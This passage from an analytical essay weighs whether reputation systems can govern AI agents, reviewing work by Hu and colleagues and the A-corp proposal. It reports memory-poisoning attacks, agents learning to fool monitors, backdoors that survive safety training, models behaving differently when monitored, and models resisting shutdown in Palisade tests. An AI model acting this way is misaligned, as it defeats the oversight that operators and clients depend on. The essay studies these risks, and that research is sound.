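Hu and colleagues trace these failures to four features of agents. The first is that operators can change an agent's parts separately, and the second is that its persona is easy to alter. They cite one study in which assigning a persona made a model's output up to six times as toxic, and another in which therapy-style and philosophical conversations made models drift from their usual character about seven times as fast.

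The third feature is that an agent's memory is detachable. In one cited attack, ordinary queries planted false memories in agents with a 98.2% success rate. The fourth is that anyone with the files can copy an agent, and outsiders can sometimes imitate a model closely by studying its answers. The imitation can benefit from its resemblance to a trusted agent while having no record of its own.

Hu and colleagues compare giving such an agent a reputation to giving a credit score to a person with dissociative identity disorder, in which distinct personality states share one body and may not share memories. Courts have never agreed on who is responsible when one personality state commits a crime. Hu and colleagues argue that agents are a harder case because they don't even have a body in common.

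They then consider the four traditional purposes of punishment. Deterrence fails because an agent carries no fear from one session to the next. Retribution fails because nothing suffers. Locking up the offender is pointless if an identical copy can start within seconds, and an agent whose weights are fixed can't reform through experience. In a thought experiment, someone tells an agent that it has been to jail for misconduct. The agent may write a convincing apology, but it retains nothing from the conversation once it is cleared.

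Deterrence depends on what an agent expects to happen next, so it can work on an AI agent that doesn't remember past punishment. An operator can include the relevant facts in the instructions for every job, for example that a lawyer will check ten clauses and that future clients will read the result. The four reasoning models that Zhu and colleagues tested had fixed weights and, as far as anyone knows, no feelings, yet all of them went from never helping to helping between 69% and 100% of the time once gossip could affect their later income.

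Hu and colleagues also overstate two mathematical results. Most cooperation survives in Friedman and Resnick's model when new names are free, but Hu and colleagues write that it collapses. The proof that fake identities can defeat a reputation function doesn't cover scores that start from raters the buyer already trusts.

Their points about swapped parts and copying are much stronger, because no choice of instructions can make yesterday's ratings describe a different model.

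### Watching agents instead of rating them

Hu and colleagues conclude that reputation is actively harmful when attached to such agents. A high score encourages people to delegate more important work to an agent that may have changed. It can shift blame from the operator to a number for which nobody is responsible. A rating system may also make regulators feel they have dealt with the problem.

Hu and colleagues would replace reputation with controls that work before or during an agent's actions. Configuration binding would reveal any change to the agent's parts. Monitoring software would compare the agent's actions with its declared intentions, and would restrict the agent or shut it down as soon as the two diverged. They acknowledge several unsolved problems, such as how small a change should count and how to stop agents from learning to fool the monitoring software. Nobody has yet tested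 how the controls would work together.

For some promises, monitoring is better than reputation. If the translation agent has promised not to send the supply agreement to any outside service, a program that blocks all outgoing connections protects the company on the first job, whereas a bad rating would only warn the next client.

But such a program can't determine whether clause 7 is correct, or identify which of several obedient, closely watched translation agents is good at legal Korean. Somebody has to judge the work, and the next buyer will want to know the verdict. Hu and colleagues' plan seems to allow for this, since a changed configuration would lead to a new evaluation and a "reputation reset", which makes sense only if the agent has a reputation. So their proposal looks more like a reputation system with strict identity rules and monitoring than a replacement for reputation.

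### Selection without fear

A record can be useful even if no agent changes its behavior because of it. Suppose half of all translation agents spoil 5% of their jobs and the other half spoil 25%. A buyer who chooses at random has a 15% chance of a bad translation. If the record perfectly identifies the more careful agents, a buyer who uses it to choose one has only a 5% chance. The record reduces the buyer's risk through selection, whereas deterrence would change how the agents behave.

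Selection works even if agents don't feel punishment or learn from the punishment of others, so two of the eight conditions aren't needed. Agents don't need memory either, as long as the registry keeps records. But past behaviour still has to predict future behaviour to some degree. If a fifth of the well-rated agents have since become careless, the buyer's risk is 9%, which is higher than 5% but much lower than 15%. The record loses all its value when half of them have become careless, and beyond that point buyers would do better to choose at random.

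Much of the disagreement with Hu and colleagues depends on that fraction. They regard an agent's score as systematically misleading rather than just noisy, because dishonest operators will build or buy good records to abuse them. None of the experiments described here measures how often that happens. It is probably more common for valuable jobs, since few people would buy a well-rated agent to cheat on $5 leaflets.

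Vallinder and Hughes's experiment removed the poorest agents after each generation, whether or not the prospect of removal had affected their behaviour. They compare this selection to users switching away from agents that do badly, or to providers replacing them. Selection favours whatever behaviour earns the most. In the best Claude run, the more generous agents were more likely to survive in six of the generations. In the best GPT-4o run, this happened in only two, and giving declined. A marketplace that keeps its highest earners will therefore get honest agents only if its buyers already avoid dishonest ones.

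*The Impact of Artificial Agents in Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity* (Pires, 2025) describes models in which artificial agents with fixed strategies mix with people who copy whichever strategies succeed. Agents that help only people in good standing make people more cooperative, even though nothing can influence the agents. Agents that help everyone make people less cooperative, because those who cheat still get help, and agents that never help can destroy cooperation entirely. A purchasing agent that always checks a seller's record before ordering could therefore improve sellers' conduct without having a reputation of its own.

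Selection also requires agents to differ. Hu and colleagues cite a 2025 index of AI agents, most of which ran on one of three model families. Buyers who reject one translation agent may end up with another that makes the same mistakes. When agents share a model, buyers are mostly choosing between operators, whose instructions, tools and checks differ.

### Who loses from a bad record

In the translation example, the operator decides whether to pay for a second pass, so reputation has to deter the operator. An operator that loses orders has good reason to change the agent, and can do so faster than an employer can retrain a person. It can add a line to the instructions, and every copy of the agent will follow the new rule the same day. An agent's parts can be changed separately, which makes its old record unreliable but also makes a bad agent easy to repair. Developers also have a reason to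 fix a model that keeps causing complaints, since operators can move to a competitor.

Hu and colleagues agree that this works today for services with an identifiable operator. They expect it to work less well in two later stages. In the first, a company's agent hires another agent, which hires a third, and the person at the top takes the blame for decisions they neither understood nor controlled. In the second, nobody is responsible for the agent. It may have been created by another agent or abandoned by its owner, or it may earn enough to pay for its own computing. They cite blockchain agents that already control their own wallets, and believe the web is moving in this direction.

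Long chains of agents pose the same difficulty as human subcontracting. The company can hold the translation agent's operator responsible for the final text, whoever did the work, and leave that operator to keep records on its own suppliers. A buyer or marketplace can refuse to deal with agents that have no owner, or demand a large deposit.

Among ownerless agents, those that pay for themselves may be the easiest to influence. If an agent needs orders to pay for its computing, a bad record can drive away customers and shut it down. An abandoned agent that keeps running on a forgotten account is much harder to influence, because neither it nor anybody else depends on its income.

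Another reply to Hu and colleagues is that reputation works on companies, which have no bodies either. They answer that a company's shareholders can lose money, its employees can lose their jobs and its executives can go to prison. That is true, but a company that runs a translation agent has the same kinds of people. Their answer therefore supports holding operators to account through their agents' records. It counts against reputation only for agents that no such company runs.

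Reviews of an AI agent differ from product reviews because the agent can change overnight and the buyer may not know who is liable for defects. A kettle stays the same after thousands of people have reviewed it, and its manufacturer is liable.

They also don't expect technical progress to solve the problem. Better training may make an agent's persona more stable, but operators will still be able to copy the agent and swap its parts. If future models keep learning while they work, a bad review might leave a lasting trace in the model. But their behaviour would also keep changing, so old ratings would predict it less well.

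### A company run by AI agents

The law could also create an entity that persists and has money to lose. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes the "A-corp", a company that AI agents run and people own. It could hold property, sign contracts and appear in court under its own name. Its owners would have to disclose who they are, and every official act would carry the company's digital signature.

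Arbel and colleagues distinguish two problems of identity. The "thin" problem is finding the person behind an agent's action, which disclosing ownership would solve. The "thick" problem is finding the right target for a penalty aimed at the agents themselves. They illustrate it with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Punishing Anna for what Betty does won't deter Betty if Betty doesn't care about Anna. If the twins care only that one of them succeeds, Anna may gladly confess to everything while Betty carries on. Copies of an agent could relate to each other in either way. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which some models resisted shutdown more strongly after learning that no other copy of them existed. This suggests that some models treat a surviving copy as a partial substitute for themselves.

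The A-corp wouldn't have to settle this for each agent, because its agents would share one pool of money. Suppose a translation A-corp has $2,000 and spends $20 a day on computing. A $500 refund for a bad translation would use up the money for 25 days of computing. Its managing agent would only have to recognise that it can't translate anything without computing power, even if it doesn't fear the loss as a human would.

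The managing agent would hold the main digital key and could give other agents limited permissions, such as spending up to $100. Because the A-corp would be liable for how they used them, Arbel and colleagues expect deterrence to make the manager share real control only with agents whose goals match its own. Selection would also act on the A-corps, since managers that chose badly would run out of money and their A-corps would disappear. Over time, the surviving A-corps should behave more like single agents with consistent goals.

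A registry could attach ratings to an A-corp and keep them attached even when its agents changed. Like attaching a record to any other operator, this would make bad ratings harder to escape but would not make good ratings more accurate.

An A-corp may also have too little money to cover a refund. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, so an A-corp with $50 could take a $500 payment, pass the money to its owner and have nothing left to refund the buyer. Courts can sometimes make owners pay when a company has too little capital, and Arbel and colleagues want courts to do so readily for A-corps. They also expect registration fees and capital requirements to discourage people from creating thousands of A-corps. But few buyers would go to court over $500, so a deposit would probably protect them better.

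The theory also assumes that the managing agent cares about the A-corp's future. An agent whose only goal is to finish its current job has no reason to save money for later ones. Selection might eventually remove such agents, but only after they had failed some clients.

Hu and colleagues regard the A-corp as a useful complement to their own view. They think it changes who is liable but doesn't give the agent itself a reputation. That may matter less to a buyer than whether somebody pays for the bad translation.

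### Agents that suspect a test

Both selection and deterrence depend on seeing how an agent normally behaves, but an agent may behave better when it thinks somebody is testing it. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers trained models to behave well until a trigger appeared. The hidden behaviour survived safety training meant to remove it. In other work they cite, models learned to appear well behaved in standard tests while acting differently where there was less monitoring.

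This possibility makes good test results, including those from games like the ones above, weaker evidence of how an agent will treat a paying client. If a registry gives each new translation agent 50 unconnected clauses with no client and no payment, the agent can easily recognise the test. The registry would learn more by hiding those clauses in an ordinary paid order. Ratings from real jobs should suffer less from this problem, provided the agent can't tell which clients will have a lawyer check the work.
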